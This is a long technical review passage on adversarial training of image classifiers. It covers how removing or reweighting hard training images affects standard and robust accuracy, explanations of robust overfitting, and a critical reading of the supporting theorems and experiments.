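| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | −0.54 | +0.68 | −1.24 | −0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | −1.22 | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.60 |

At 8/255, robust accuracy rose and standard accuracy fell in all eight cases. Most gains are under one percentage point, and Lee and colleagues report no confidence intervals, but eight changes in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

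The gain of 5.67 points on SVHN is an outlier. The PGD network trained on all of SVHN reached only 35.20% under Adaptive Auto Attack, compared with 47.46% for the corresponding TRADES network. Removing hard samples may have helped so much because the baseline was poor.

The benefit disappears as the budget shrinks. At 4/255, removing hard samples helped PGD training but slightly hurt TRADES. At 2/255, it lowered both standard and robust accuracy with both methods. This fits the proof by Lee and colleagues that attacks increase the difficulty of hard images more than that of easy ones. With a small budget, most hard images are presumably still learnable, so removing them loses useful data.

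Lee and colleagues tried removing shares of up to 35% and found that about 20% was best for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They report no repeated runs, so this figure is less certain than it seems.

The mix of classes raises a more serious doubt. The hardest images are mostly animals, so removing them leaves a larger share of vehicles in the training set. When Lee and colleagues removed equal numbers from each class, the gain almost disappeared. They argue that balancing is the wrong choice because some classes are harder than others, so a balanced selection includes images that do no harm. But removal may also make the network more robust on vehicles at the expense of cats and birds. Robust accuracy for each class would settle this. Lee and colleagues report separate robust accuracy figures for the five easier and the five harder classes for label smoothing, but not for removal.

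### Training on only the hardest or only the easiest images

The contrast between hard and easy images is much clearer when a network trains on only one kind. Lee and colleagues trained networks on either the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest images in CIFAR-10, first without attacks and then with three attack budgets.

| Training | Easiest 10,000: standard | Easiest 10,000: robust | Hardest 10,000: standard | Hardest 10,000: robust |
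|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 78.46% | – | 77.60% | – |
| PGD, 2/255 | 75.66% | 62.00% | 45.47% | 22.54% |
| PGD, 4/255 | 69.65% | 51.51% | 32.17% | 9.04% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 61.63% | 39.56% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

With standard training, the two sets are almost equally useful. The network trained on the 10,000 hard images classified 77.60% of new images correctly, which rules out the simplest explanation for the hard images, that most of their labels are wrong or meaningless.

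The hard set is nearly useless for adversarial training. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, the network trained on it classified only 19.92% of unaltered test images correctly, and 8.68% under attack. The second figure is lower than the 10% robust accuracy of a classifier that labels every image "ship", since CIFAR-10's test set has ten equally common classes and no attack can change that classifier's output.

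Even an attack of 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget, lowered the standard accuracy of the network with the hard images by 32 points, compared with less than three points for the network with the easy ones. Small perturbations seem to destroy most of what a network learns from the hard images in standard training.

The experiment shows that hard images cannot support robust learning by themselves, but they may still be useful in a normal training set. A network that has already learned from thousands of clear pictures of deer may be able to use a blurred one, even though it could not learn from blurred pictures alone. The hard set also has an unusual mix of classes. The removal experiments are better evidence of what hard images add to the rest of the training set.

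### Why standard accuracy falls

In these experiments, removing hard samples mostly raises one kind of accuracy and lowers the other. When Lee and colleagues removed the 10,000 hardest images from the training set, robust accuracy rose by 1.56 points and standard accuracy fell by 2.49 points. The gap between the two, which is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly only when they are not attacked, shrank from 35.39% to 31.34%. Most of this reduction came from the loss of standard accuracy.

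Ge, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, found a similar trade-off without removing any samples. They scored each CIFAR-10 training image by the probability the network gave the correct class under attack, averaged over the epochs so far with more weight on recent ones. After epoch 50 of training with TRADES, they changed how strongly the network learned from the 30% of images with the lowest scores and the 30% with the highest. TRADES suits this experiment because its two loss terms can be weighted separately.

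When Ge and colleagues raised the weight of the ordinary loss for the hard images from 1 to 1.5, standard accuracy rose noticeably, but robust accuracy declined later in training. Lowering the weight to 0.5 made that decline smaller, but standard accuracy fell a lot. Making the same changes for the easy images had little effect, probably because the network had already learned to classify them well.

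The penalty for unstable answers worked differently. Raising it on the easy images was a more efficient way to gain robustness, because it reduced standard accuracy less than raising it on the hard images did. Lowering it on the hard images was a more efficient way to gain standard accuracy. The hard images therefore seem to matter mainly for standard accuracy and the easy ones mainly for robustness, which would explain why removing the hard images lowers standard accuracy so much and robustness so little.

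### The gap between standard and adversarial training

Adversarial training usually gives lower standard accuracy than standard training on the same images. Dong and colleagues measure this cost as

gap = standard accuracy after standard training − standard accuracy after adversarial training

The accuracy gap is how much lower accuracy on unaltered test images is after adversarial training than after standard training. For example, if standard training reaches 94% and adversarial training reaches 84%, the gap is ten percentage points. The gap was calculated for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet as more and more training images were removed, always using the network from the last epoch.

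Removing the hardest images first steadily narrowed the gap in standard accuracy between standard and adversarial training, while removing images at random left the gap unchanged or widened it. When only the easiest 10% remained, the two methods had about the same standard accuracy on all three datasets, with PGD training slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. According to Dong and colleagues, researchers had previously seen adversarial training improve standard accuracy only on MNIST or with extremely small training sets of around 100 images.

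The comparison with random removal shows that training on fewer images does not by itself close the gap. The conflict between accuracy and robustness must therefore depend on which images the network learns from, and the hard images account for much of it.

However, the gap can narrow without any improvement in adversarial training, because standard training benefits from hard images and loses accuracy when they are removed. In the results for 20% removal at 8/255, adversarial training lost standard accuracy as well.

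Lee and colleagues also found a smaller gap for easier images, but their gap did not vanish as Dong and colleagues' did. At 8/255, their networks for the 10,000 hardest images had a gap of 58 points. Adversarial training still left a gap of 17 points in the networks for the 10,000 easiest, which make up a fifth of CIFAR-10. Dong and colleagues used an even easier tenth, a smaller network and a longer training run, any of which might explain the difference.

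Hard images don't always help standard training either. Lee and colleagues built a small training set from 5,000 hard and 5,000 random CIFAR-10 images, trained on it for 100 epochs, and then either removed the hard half or kept it. Removing it improved standard accuracy under standard training, but by less than it improved robust accuracy under adversarial training. A small dataset in which half the images are hard seems to contain too many of them even for standard training.

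### Why removal is a poor defence

Dong and colleagues advise against removing hard samples as a defence because it lowers standard accuracy. In their TRADES experiment at 8/255, removal raised accuracy under attack by 1.17 points but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 3.57 points. Most images a classifier processes in ordinary use are unaltered.

Anyone who trains with TRADES can already trade standard accuracy for robustness by raising the weight of the penalty, without ranking any images. Dong and colleagues kept this weight at 6 throughout, so it is unclear whether removing hard samples gains more robustness for the same loss of standard accuracy. Removal does compare well with training against a stronger attack. When they raised the perturbation budget for PGD training from 8/255 to 12/255 on the full dataset, robust accuracy rose by 0.83 points and standard accuracy fell by 7.84.

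They would prefer a training method that learns from the hard images while also adding robustness. None of the existing methods they tried did this reliably without a larger network, and they leave open whether such a method exists.

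## Do hard samples cause robust overfitting?

Most of the removal experiments compared networks at their best epoch, where hard samples made little difference to robust accuracy. They matter much more at the end of training. Robust overfitting, the fall in robust test accuracy that follows the first cut in the learning rate, can disappear when enough hard samples are left out of the training set. Three research groups attribute robust overfitting to hard samples, based on this and similar evidence. A fourth group eliminated it by removing samples with a small loss, which seems to contradict this explanation.

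### Training without the hard samples

Dong and colleagues measured robust overfitting as the gap between a network's robust accuracy at its best epoch and at its last. On CIFAR-10, the gap shrank steadily as they removed more of the hardest images before training. It vanished once about 30% of the images were gone with PGD training, or about 50% with TRADES. When they removed images at random, a clear gap usually remained whatever the size of the training set.

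The comparison with random removal shows that the smaller training set did not cause the reduction in overfitting. In ordinary machine learning, training on fewer samples usually makes overfitting worse. With PGD training, removing up to 40% of the images lowered robust accuracy at the best epoch by less than one point, so the gap between the best and last epochs must have closed because the last epoch improved.

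The shares are surprisingly large. In CIFAR-10, 30% is 15,000 images and 50% is 25,000, far more than the dataset's few wrong labels could account for. If hard samples cause robust overfitting, then many fairly ordinary photographs contribute to it. Oddly, TRADES needs more images removed, even though it should already put less pressure on the network to fit hard ones.

### Training on only easy, random or hard images

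Liu and colleagues trained an 18-layer network separately on the easiest 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the hardest 10,000 and a random 10,000, measuring difficulty by average loss. Each set had 1,000 images per class. They trained for 200 epochs, using PGD with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

The network trained on random images overfitted in the usual way. With the easiest images, robust test accuracy did not fall during training. The network trained on the hardest images overfitted more severely than the one trained on random images, and its robust test accuracy never rose clearly above the 10% expected from guessing.

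Because the sets had the same mix of classes, the difference can't come from an excess of cats and birds among the hard images. Liu and colleagues also checked whether the training procedure had failed on the hard set. Lower learning rates, the Adam optimiser and training for 600 epochs didn't help, although Adam fitted the training images better. The same pattern appeared across the three sets on SVHN, with 20,000 images in each.

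The overfitting depended on the attack used in training. With standard training or a weak one-step attack, models trained on even the hardest images reached a useful test accuracy on the kind of input they were trained on, and did not overfit severely. With PGD, the decline in test accuracy grew as the budget rose, for both the random and the hardest images.

These experiments show that a model trained only on hard images overfits badly. A normal training set also contains many easy images, which might make the hard ones less harmful.

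### What the network is fitting when robustness falls

Liu and colleagues trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set and tracked the average loss of images grouped by difficulty. Early in training, the loss of the easiest tenth fell much faster than that of the harder groups. Late in training, the loss fell fastest for the hardest tenth and for another group from the harder half, while robust test error rose.

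Lee and colleagues found a matching pattern in a larger network. When they cut the learning rate at epoch 100, its accuracy under attack began to climb on the 10,000 hardest training images and to drop rapidly on the test images. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest training images did not change. Under standard training, test accuracy fell only marginally after the cut. Larger attack budgets steepened both the rise on the hard training images and the fall on the test images.

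The timing fits the idea that learning the hard images causes robust overfitting, but it doesn't prove it. Cutting the learning rate affects how the network fits every image, so the cut could produce both changes without one causing the other. Accuracy can also miss changes in how the network fits the easy images, because the loss on a correctly classified image can fall from 0.3 to 0.03 without affecting accuracy. The removal experiments are stronger evidence because they change the training set but keep the learning-rate schedule the same.

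### More hard images can still help

Hard images in the training set are not enough to make the network worse. Liu and colleagues started with the 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 images and added harder ones to reach 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 and then all 50,000. They did the same on SVHN, starting from 20,000. When they used validation images to pick the best epoch, the network improved as the training set grew, but the network from the last epoch did not necessarily improve.

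So the hard images still helped before overfitting set in. This differs slightly from Dong and colleagues' finding that the hardest fifth of CIFAR-10 added no measurable robustness even at the best epoch. The two studies used different difficulty scores and training schedules, and variation between runs could easily hide a small benefit. Both results are compatible with the view that the harm comes from fitting hard images closely, late in training.

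### The opposing result

*Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared the losses of training images across networks trained on CIFAR-10 with attack budgets from 0 to 10/255. With weak attacks, there was no robust overfitting, and most training images had a small loss. With strong attacks, robust overfitting was pronounced, and many images had large losses while many others had small ones.

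This suggested two possible causes of robust overfitting. One was the large losses, which distinguish strong attacks from weak ones. The other was the small losses, since a strong attack should produce large losses and had apparently failed on the images with small losses.

To decide between them, Yu and colleagues trained with a budget of 8/255 and left out images whose loss lay in a chosen range. They left out small-loss images from the start of training, but kept large-loss images until about epoch 100, just before overfitting normally starts, because removing them earlier could make training unstable. Robust overfitting disappeared when they left out the small-loss images, but continued much as before when they left out the large-loss ones. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with a larger network, and with attacks that limit the total length of the perturbation instead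 of the change to each colour value.

Yu and colleagues then divided the small-loss images into those that already had a small loss before the learning rate was cut at epoch 100 and those that reached one only afterwards. The second group, which they call "transformed", caused most of the overfitting. They argue that as the network becomes more robust during training, attacks on some images become weaker, and training on these weakened attacks eventually does harm. They contrast this with *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, which they read as attributing the overfitting to large-loss images.

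### MLCAT: raising the loss of small-loss samples

Leaving out images shrinks the training set, so Yu and colleagues designed minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT), which keeps them but makes them harder to fit. In each batch, MLCAT attacks the images as usual and compares each image's loss with a threshold. It trains normally on images above the threshold and uses one of two adjustments to raise the loss of those below it.

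The simpler adjustment, loss scaling, multiplies a small loss L by the threshold divided by L. With a threshold of 1.5, a loss of 0.3 is multiplied by 5 and a loss of 0.03 by 50, so both become 1.5. The multiplier also enlarges the gradient, which would normally shrink as the network fits an image. Yu and colleagues compare this to training on these images with a learning rate too large for the network to fit them closely.

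The other adjustment changes the network instead. It finds the direction in which a change to the parameters would most increase the total loss of the small-loss images, and temporarily moves the parameters that way:

v = γ · (‖θ‖ / ‖g‖) · g

Here g is the gradient of the small-loss images' total loss with respect to the parameters θ, and γ sets the size of the move relative to that of the parameters. The method uses these images' losses at θ + v in the update, so the network is trained to fit them even after its parameters have shifted in an unfavourable direction.

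The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a pre-activation ResNet-18 after training with a budget of 8/255. The last row shows results for an older method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which shifts the parameters to increase the loss of all images in the batch.

| Method | PGD, best epoch | PGD, last epoch | AutoAttack, best epoch | AutoAttack, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 52.29% | 44.43% | 47.99% | 42.08% |
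| MLCAT, loss scaling | 56.90% | 56.87% | 28.12% | 26.93% |
| MLCAT, weight perturbation | 58.48% | 57.65% | 50.70% | 50.32% |
| AWP | 55.54% | 54.64% | 49.94% | 49.69% |

Loss scaling performs very well under PGD but very poorly under AutoAttack, where its best epoch is almost 20 points below that of plain PGD training. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of scaled losses, which leave a network sensitive to attacks that rescale its class scores. They consider it unimportant because they built this version only to test the cause of robust overfitting. But a network with 28% robust accuracy has much less accuracy to lose than one with 48%, so the small fall of 1.19 points is weak evidence about the cause.

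Weight perturbation raised AutoAttack accuracy at the best epoch by 2.71 points and cut the drop after that epoch from 5.91 points to 0.38, without lowering standard accuracy. On CIFAR-100 the drop shrank from 5.20 points to 0.38. On SVHN it shrank only from 4.73 to 2.14, so weight perturbation did not eliminate the drop there.

However, AWP treats all images alike and reduced the fall just as well, to 0.25 points, so the success of this version doesn't show that small-loss images in particular cause overfitting. Restricting the shift to small-loss images raised AutoAttack accuracy at the best epoch by 0.76 points but didn't reduce overfitting any further.

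The threshold is also higher than the phrase "small loss" suggests. A loss of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of 22% for the labelled class, so some images below the threshold are misclassified. For CIFAR-100, Yu and colleagues set the threshold at 4.0, which corresponds to a probability of 1.8%. Guessing evenly among the 100 classes would give 1%, so MLCAT here interferes with almost every image from which the network has learned anything.

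### Do the two results conflict?

The two sides sort images differently. Dong, Liu, Lee and their colleagues rank them by a record covering many epochs, while Yu and colleagues use the current loss, which changes from epoch to epoch.

Suppose a blurred photograph of a deer has an average loss of 2.5 in the first 100 epochs and 0.3 in the next 100, while a clear photograph of a ship has 0.4 and then 0.1. Over all 200 epochs the deer averages 1.4 and the ship 0.25, so the deer ranks as much harder. But at epoch 150 both have a small loss. The deer is also a transformed image, because its loss became small only after the learning rate was cut. One side would blame the deer because it is a hard image that the network has just memorised, and the other because its loss has become too small.

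This reconciliation is an inference from the separate experiments, but several of their results support it. In Liu and colleagues' full-set experiment, the loss fell fastest on harder images late in training, as expected if many of them were transformed. Images that already had a small loss before the cut did little damage in Yu and colleagues' experiments, and easy images did little damage in the other studies. A small loss can't be harmful in itself, because networks trained with weak attacks have mostly small losses and don't overfit.

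The failure of large-loss removal is harder to explain. At epoch 100 many hard images should still have a large loss, so removing those images should have helped. The studies differ in when and how they removed images:

| Study | Images removed | Time of removal | Effect on robust overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Hardest over earlier full runs | Before training | Vanished at about 30% (PGD) or 50% (TRADES) |
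| Liu and colleagues | All but the easiest 10,000 | Before training | None occurred |
| Lee and colleagues | Hardest 10% over the first 90 epochs | At epoch 90 | Not measured, but robust accuracy at the best epoch rose by 0.76 points with PGD |
| Yu and colleagues | Small current loss | From the start of training | Vanished |
| Yu and colleagues | Large current loss | From about epoch 100 | Remained |

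One possible explanation is that too few images were removed. Dong and colleagues had to remove about 15,000 before the fall disappeared, and a filter that catches only the largest losses might catch far fewer. The current loss is also an unsteady measure of difficulty because it can drop quickly after the learning rate is cut, so a hard image might fall below the limit and stay in training. Late removal is probably not the whole explanation, since Lee and colleagues raised robust accuracy at the best epoch by removing hard images at epoch 90, but they did not measure whether the later fall disappeared.

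To test this reconciliation, researchers could measure each image's difficulty in separate training runs and record its loss just before the cut and at several epochs after it. They could then count how many transformed images fall into each tenth of the difficulty ranking. If most are in the harder tenths, the two sides are largely describing the same images. If most are easy or average, the two sides do disagree. To find out which images cause robust overfitting, one run could leave out only the hard transformed images and another could leave out the same number of easier ones.

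Instance-adaptive adversarial training gives each image its own attack budget, which grows when the network withstands a stronger attack on the image and shrinks when the current attack succeeds. Liu and colleagues found that this method clearly reduced robust overfitting, and they conclude that it works by not forcing the network to fit hard images. The budgets correlated strongly with their difficulty score (0.844), so hard images received weaker attacks. But the method also attacks easy images more strongly, which raises small losses much as MLCAT does. Either change could explain the benefit, so the result does not separate the two accounts.

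### Where the dispute stands

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still explain robust overfitting in several ways. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) names memorisation of non-robust examples as a key factor, along with sharp loss landscapes, in which a small change to the parameters raises the loss a lot. Sharp loss landscapes would help explain why AWP works without selecting images. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists work on harmful subsets of adversarial examples alongside explanations based on training stability and the complexity of what the network has to represent. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) bases its explanation on the features that networks learn for different classes.

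*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a shared cause of robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting. In catastrophic overfitting, which can occur in training with one-step attacks, robust accuracy against multi-step attacks suddenly drops to nearly zero. The paper groups training samples by loss, as Yu and colleagues do, and proposes one remedy for both kinds of overfitting.

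*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that earlier work proposed heuristics against robust overfitting without tracing it to a fundamental limitation of adversarial training. It replaces the min-max objective with one that gives the attacker a separate goal, based on the margin between the labelled class's score and the scores of the other classes. This eliminated robust overfitting in the paper's experiments. The method changes the attack, and AWP changes the parameter updates, but neither requires removing hard samples. Hard samples therefore can't be a sufficient cause of robust overfitting, even if ordinary PGD training overfits mainly by fitting them.

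## Why would fitting hard samples make a model less robust?

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why fitting hard images closely during PGD training could make a network less robust on other images. Lee and colleagues argue that the network memorises details of the hard images that do not help on new ones. Liu and colleagues argue that to fit hard images, a network has to change its output more abruptly between similar inputs. Dong and colleagues argue that attacks on ambiguous images add genuine features of another class, and that training on these altered images makes the network worse at recognising that class.

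### Robust and non-robust features

A feature is any quantity that a network can compute from an image, such as the roundness of an outline or a faint regularity in the texture of fur. Lee and colleagues use a definition that Andrew Ilyas and others published in 2019. For two classes with labels y = −1 and y = +1, a feature g is useful if

average of y · g(x) ≥ ρ

for some positive number ρ, and it is also robust if

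average of [the smallest y · g(x + δ) within the budget] ≥ ρ

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Suppose an attacker can shift any feature by 0.5. A feature that averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other would still average 0.5 in the right direction under attack, so it is robust. A feature that averages +0.3 and −0.3 would average 0.2 in the wrong direction, so it is non-robust.

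Non-robust features can be very informative together. For example, averaging 100 weak, non-robust features, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1, reduces the noise to 0.1. A classifier that uses this average is right 99.9% of the time, while one that uses a single robust feature with noise of standard deviation 1 is right only 84% of the time. But under attack, the first classifier's accuracy drops to 2%, while the second's is still 69%. Standard training therefore favours the many weak features, and adversarial training has to make the model stop relying on them.

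### What an attack does to samples near the boundary

Lee and colleagues start with the linear classifier described earlier, in which a sample's loss gradient is proportional to 1 − σ(d) at distance d from the decision boundary. They prove that an attack widens the gap between the gradients of a hard sample at distance d₁ and an easy one at distance d₂, provided that

0 < ε < (d₁ + d₂)/2

The table works this out for distances of 1 and 3 and a budget of 0.5.

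| | Hard sample, d = 1 | Easy sample, d = 3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.269 | 0.047 | 0.222 |
| ε = 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.076 | 0.302 |

The attack adds 0.109 to the gradient of the hard sample and 0.028 to that of the easy one. This gap widens as the budget ε grows, up to the theorem's limit of ε = 2.

However, the theorem concerns the difference between the gradients, which grows under attack, while their ratio shrinks. The hard sample's gradient is 5.7 times as large as the easy sample's without an attack and 5.0 times as large with one. In this model, the hard sample's share of the total gradient therefore falls slightly, from 85% to 83%. Real networks may differ, since a larger budget raised their errors almost only on hard images.

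A large gradient also shows only that a sample changes the parameters a lot, not that this change makes the network less robust on other images. Lee and colleagues therefore use a separate model to explain the harm.

### The memorisation feature

In this model, each sample is either normal or hard and has three kinds of feature: one strong feature, many weak ones and a "memorisation feature". The table gives the average value of each, where y is the label, η is a positive number and β is between 0 and 1. Every feature that isn't fixed at zero also has noise with a standard deviation of 1.

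| Feature | Normal sample | Hard sample in training | Hard sample, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | ηy | 0 | 0 |
| Each weak feature | βηy | βηy | βηy |
| Memorisation | 0 | ηy | βηy |

The budget ε lies between βη and η, so the strong feature is robust and the weak ones are not. The memorisation feature represents details specific to a hard sample, and it is robust on the training samples but not on new ones.

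Adversarial training on m normal and n hard samples gives the weak features a weight of zero. The other two weights are

w_strong = m/√(m² + n²) and w_mem = n/√(m² + n²)

With 40,000 normal and 10,000 hard samples, they are 0.97 and 0.24. Lee and colleagues then prove two theorems about a classifier f that outputs the sign of the weighted sum plus a constant b, called the bias.

- **Theorem 6.** On new normal samples, P[f(x) = y] and P[f(x + δ) = y] both fall as n grows.
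- **Theorem 7.** On new hard samples, P[f(x) = y] rises as n grows, but P[f(x + δ) = y] falls.

Here P[f(x) = y] is the standard accuracy and P[f(x + δ) = y] is the robust accuracy. More hard samples therefore always lower robust accuracy, but they can raise or lower standard accuracy. Lee and colleagues calculate that overall standard accuracy rises with n as long as n³ ≤ βm³, which would explain why removing hard samples usually lowers standard accuracy.

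### Problems with the theorems

Theorem 6 depends on the bias b. A new normal sample has no memorisation feature, so the classifier's output is the sign of w_strong · x_strong + b. If b = 0, this is the sign of x_strong for any positive w_strong, so adding hard samples doesn't change how the classifier labels normal ones.

The proof in the appendix assumes that the bias b is not zero, a condition missing from the theorem. Nothing in the model makes b nonzero. The training problem that Lee and colleagues solve does not include b, and its best value is zero because the two classes are equally common and mirror images of each other.

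The effect is tiny even with a non-zero bias. For η = 1, ε = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the formula in the proof gives a robust accuracy on normal samples of 68.80% with no hard samples and 68.78% when a fifth of the training set is hard. Removing the hardest fifth of CIFAR-10 produced a measured gain of 1.56 points.

Theorem 7 partly holds without the bias. A classifier trained without hard samples is right on half of them, which is chance. With β = 0.3, training on hard samples raises standard accuracy on new ones to 62% and lowers robust accuracy to 42%, regardless of how many hard samples the training set contains.

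The calculation also leaves out attacks that shift the memorisation feature of normal samples, where the feature is zero, although it includes them for hard samples. If the attacker could shift the feature in both, training with these values would give it no weight unless more than half of the samples were hard.

The conclusion also depends heavily on the assumption that hard samples have no robust features, since samples without robust features can't teach a network to rely on them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that real data may not split neatly into normal and hard samples. Harder images also improved robust accuracy when training stopped early, which suggests that many of them contain some robust features.

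### The held-out test

To support their assumption, Lee and colleagues trained one network on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and another on all but the 5,000 hardest, then tested both on those 5,000 images under attack. The network trained on them reached up to 100% robust accuracy, and the other reached about 0%. When they repeated the experiment with the 5,000 easiest images, the network that had not seen them still classified many correctly.

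Lee and colleagues conclude that a memorisation feature must exist. They argue that the network trained on the other 45,000 images should have recognised some of the hard images if those had robust features, and that no network could have fitted the hard images under attack if they had only non-robust features.

The test is good evidence that the network memorises these images, but the way they were chosen and held out makes the result less surprising. Lee and colleagues chose the 5,000 images because a network kept misclassifying them even while training on them, so a network that never trained on them was likely to misclassify them too. They also held out all 5,000 at once. A hard image of an aeroplane seen from below may have had a few similar images in the training set, but most of those were probably hard too and also held out.

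Failure on a held-out image also doesn't prove that the image lacks robust features. The wing shape of that aeroplane may be clear under attack, but a network that has seen very few aeroplanes from below has not learned that the shape indicates an aeroplane. The test also measures accuracy only on the 5,000 images themselves, so it doesn't show whether memorising them makes the network worse on others.

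During PGD training on all of CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues measured the size of the activations in the network's second-to-last layer, which earlier work had linked to robust features. Early in training, the activations were much larger for the easiest tenth of the images than for harder ones. Late in training, the activations for harder images caught up, while robust test error rose. So the network does extract something from hard images at that stage, but we can't tell from the size of an activation whether the feature is useful on new images.

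### Margins in a linear model

The theory of Liu and colleagues does not need a memorisation feature. They first consider logistic regression, a linear classifier, on data with more dimensions than samples. If a straight boundary can separate the two classes even under attack, the direction of the weights w approaches that of

ŵ = the shortest w for which yᵢ · (w · xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training sample

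This is the max-margin solution, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training samples. Only those samples determine the boundary, so moving a distant sample even farther away does not change it. They are also the hardest samples, because they have the largest losses.

To calculate the effect on new data, Liu and colleagues assume that the samples come from several groups. In group k, the two classes are centred at distances +r_k and −r_k along the same line, with noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction. A small r_k makes a group hard, because the classes overlap more. For a classifier trained only on group l, they prove that with high probability the error under attack is

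R(r_l, ε) = Σₖ pₖ · P(Z > rₖ · g(r_l) − ε)

where p_k is the share of group k in the test data and Z is a standard normal variable. The factor g(r_l) measures how closely the learned direction matches the true one, with 1 for a perfect match. It is smaller for a hard group, where noise influences the learned direction more. The proof requires far more dimensions than samples.

Suppose g is 0.9 after training on an easy group and 0.6 after training on a hard one, and all test samples have r = 2. Without an attack, the error rates are 3.6% and 11.5%. With ε = 1, they are 21.2% and 42.1%. The gap grows from about 8 to 21 percentage points, and Liu and colleagues prove that it grows with ε as long as the data remain separable.

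But in this model the budget matters only at test time. An attack lowers the score of every training sample by the same amount, ε times the length of w, so it does not change which direction has the largest margin. Adversarial and standard training therefore produce the same boundary. The model can explain why poor training data do more damage under a stronger test attack, but not why hard images would particularly harm adversarial training. It also implies that hard samples are worse for standard accuracy, but in standard training the hard half of CIFAR-10 gave higher standard accuracy than the easy half.

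### The Lipschitz constant of a network

For nonlinear models such as deep networks, Liu and colleagues use the Lipschitz constant, which is the smallest number L for which

|f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ L · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

holds for every pair of inputs. It limits how steeply the output can change. Suppose a network outputs +0.5 for an image, and a negative output would mean the other class. If L = 10, an attacker has to move the image by at least 0.05 to change the class. If L = 100, a move of 0.005 may be enough.

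Liu and colleagues prove a lower limit on L for a network that fits hard samples well. They measure difficulty by σ², the variance of the label y given the image, which is high when the image leaves the label uncertain. If 99% of images like a given one have the label +1 and the rest −1, the variance is 0.04. If the split is 80 to 20, it is 0.64. The key quantity is

γ = σ² + h² − C

where C is the mean squared error on the attacked training samples and h is a lower limit on how far an attack can move the network's output. With C = 0.1 and h ignored, γ is 0.54 for the 80–20 images and −0.06 for the 99–1 images. The theorem applies only if γ is at least zero. For a network with very many parameters, it then gives approximately

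L ≥ (γ/128) · √(N · D / (M · c · log(4WJ/γ)))

for N training samples with D input values each and a network with M parameters. W limits the size of the parameter space, J limits how fast the output changes with the parameters, and c comes from an assumption about the data. Roughly, this assumption is that a function that changes slowly must have nearly the same value on most samples in a group.

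When images do not predict their labels, a network can fit those labels only by giving different outputs for similar images, which requires a steep function. A larger ε can raise h and so raise the limit. Longer training also raises the limit by lowering C, so the theorem is consistent with robust overfitting starting late in training.

However, the limit is far too low to explain the size of the effect. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 10 million parameters, it is only about 0.014γ if c and the logarithm are both 1. Liu and colleagues could not compute their networks' true Lipschitz constants, but they estimated upper limits for networks trained on 10,000 images each.

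| Training images | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 10,000 | 59,100 | 60,600 | 145,400 |
| Random 10,000 | 289,800 | 799,600 | 936,300 |
| Hardest 10,000 | 724,200 | 1,176,000 | 5,672,400 |

The estimate for the hardest images is 12 times as high as for the easiest at 2/255, and 39 times as high at 8/255. The theory predicts this pattern, but upper limits can be loose, so a higher limit does not guarantee a steeper network. In another test, with attacks that limit the total length of the perturbation, the hardest images again gave much higher estimates, but the estimates did not rise consistently with the budget.

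The definition of difficulty also restricts the theorem to ambiguous and mislabelled images. A clear picture of an aeroplane from below has an almost certain label, so its σ² is close to zero even if such pictures are rare.

### Features of another class

Dong and colleagues start with how images look after an attack on a robust network. With an attack budget of 16/255, easy CIFAR-10 images still clearly showed their own class, but hard ones took on obvious characteristics of the class that the network now predicted. This budget is twice the one usually used in training, so the change would be less marked in normal training.

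They suggest that this happens in training as follows. A blurred photograph labelled "deer" could also show a horse. The attack changes the image to make the network less confident in "deer", and the easiest way to do this is to make the animal look more like a horse. The network then trains on a picture with real horse features and the label "deer", which weakens its ability to recognise horses.

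If the network is already fairly robust, the features that fool it are also robust, so fitting hard samples makes it forget some of the robust features of horses. This could explain why robustness falls only after the network has become robust.

Dong and colleagues tested the idea with targeted attacks, which push an image towards a chosen class. In one version, they pushed airplane images towards "truck" and all other images towards "airplane", then trained an existing network on the attacked images for another 30 epochs. They repeated this with "automobile" and "ship" in place of "airplane".

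Standard accuracy on the target class clearly fell when Dong and colleagues started with a network from standard training, and robust accuracy on that class clearly fell when they started with the best network from adversarial training. In both cases, accuracy on the other classes was comparable between the versions. When they used only the easier images, accuracy on the target class did not fall noticeably more than on the others.

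This is the most direct evidence for any of the three explanations because the experiments changed the supposed cause and the damage appeared in the predicted class. But they cover only three target classes, chosen because the networks recognised them best. The training set of easier images was also smaller, and Dong and colleagues do not describe a comparison with a random set of the same size. Ordinary PGD attacks do not push nearly all images towards a single class, so the effect is probably weaker in normal training.

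### Adversarial training with random labels

All three explanations assume that a network can fit adversarially perturbed training images without learning anything that makes it robust on new ones. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, by a separate group (Yinpeng Dong and colleagues), tested this in an extreme case by replacing every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one and adversarially training a WideResNet-28-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

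When trained with TRADES, the network reached 99.55% robust accuracy on the training images with random labels and 99.65% with true labels. On the test images, its robust accuracy was 0.15% after training on random labels and 37.47% after training on true ones. Near-perfect robust accuracy in training therefore doesn't mean that a network has learned any robust features of the classes.

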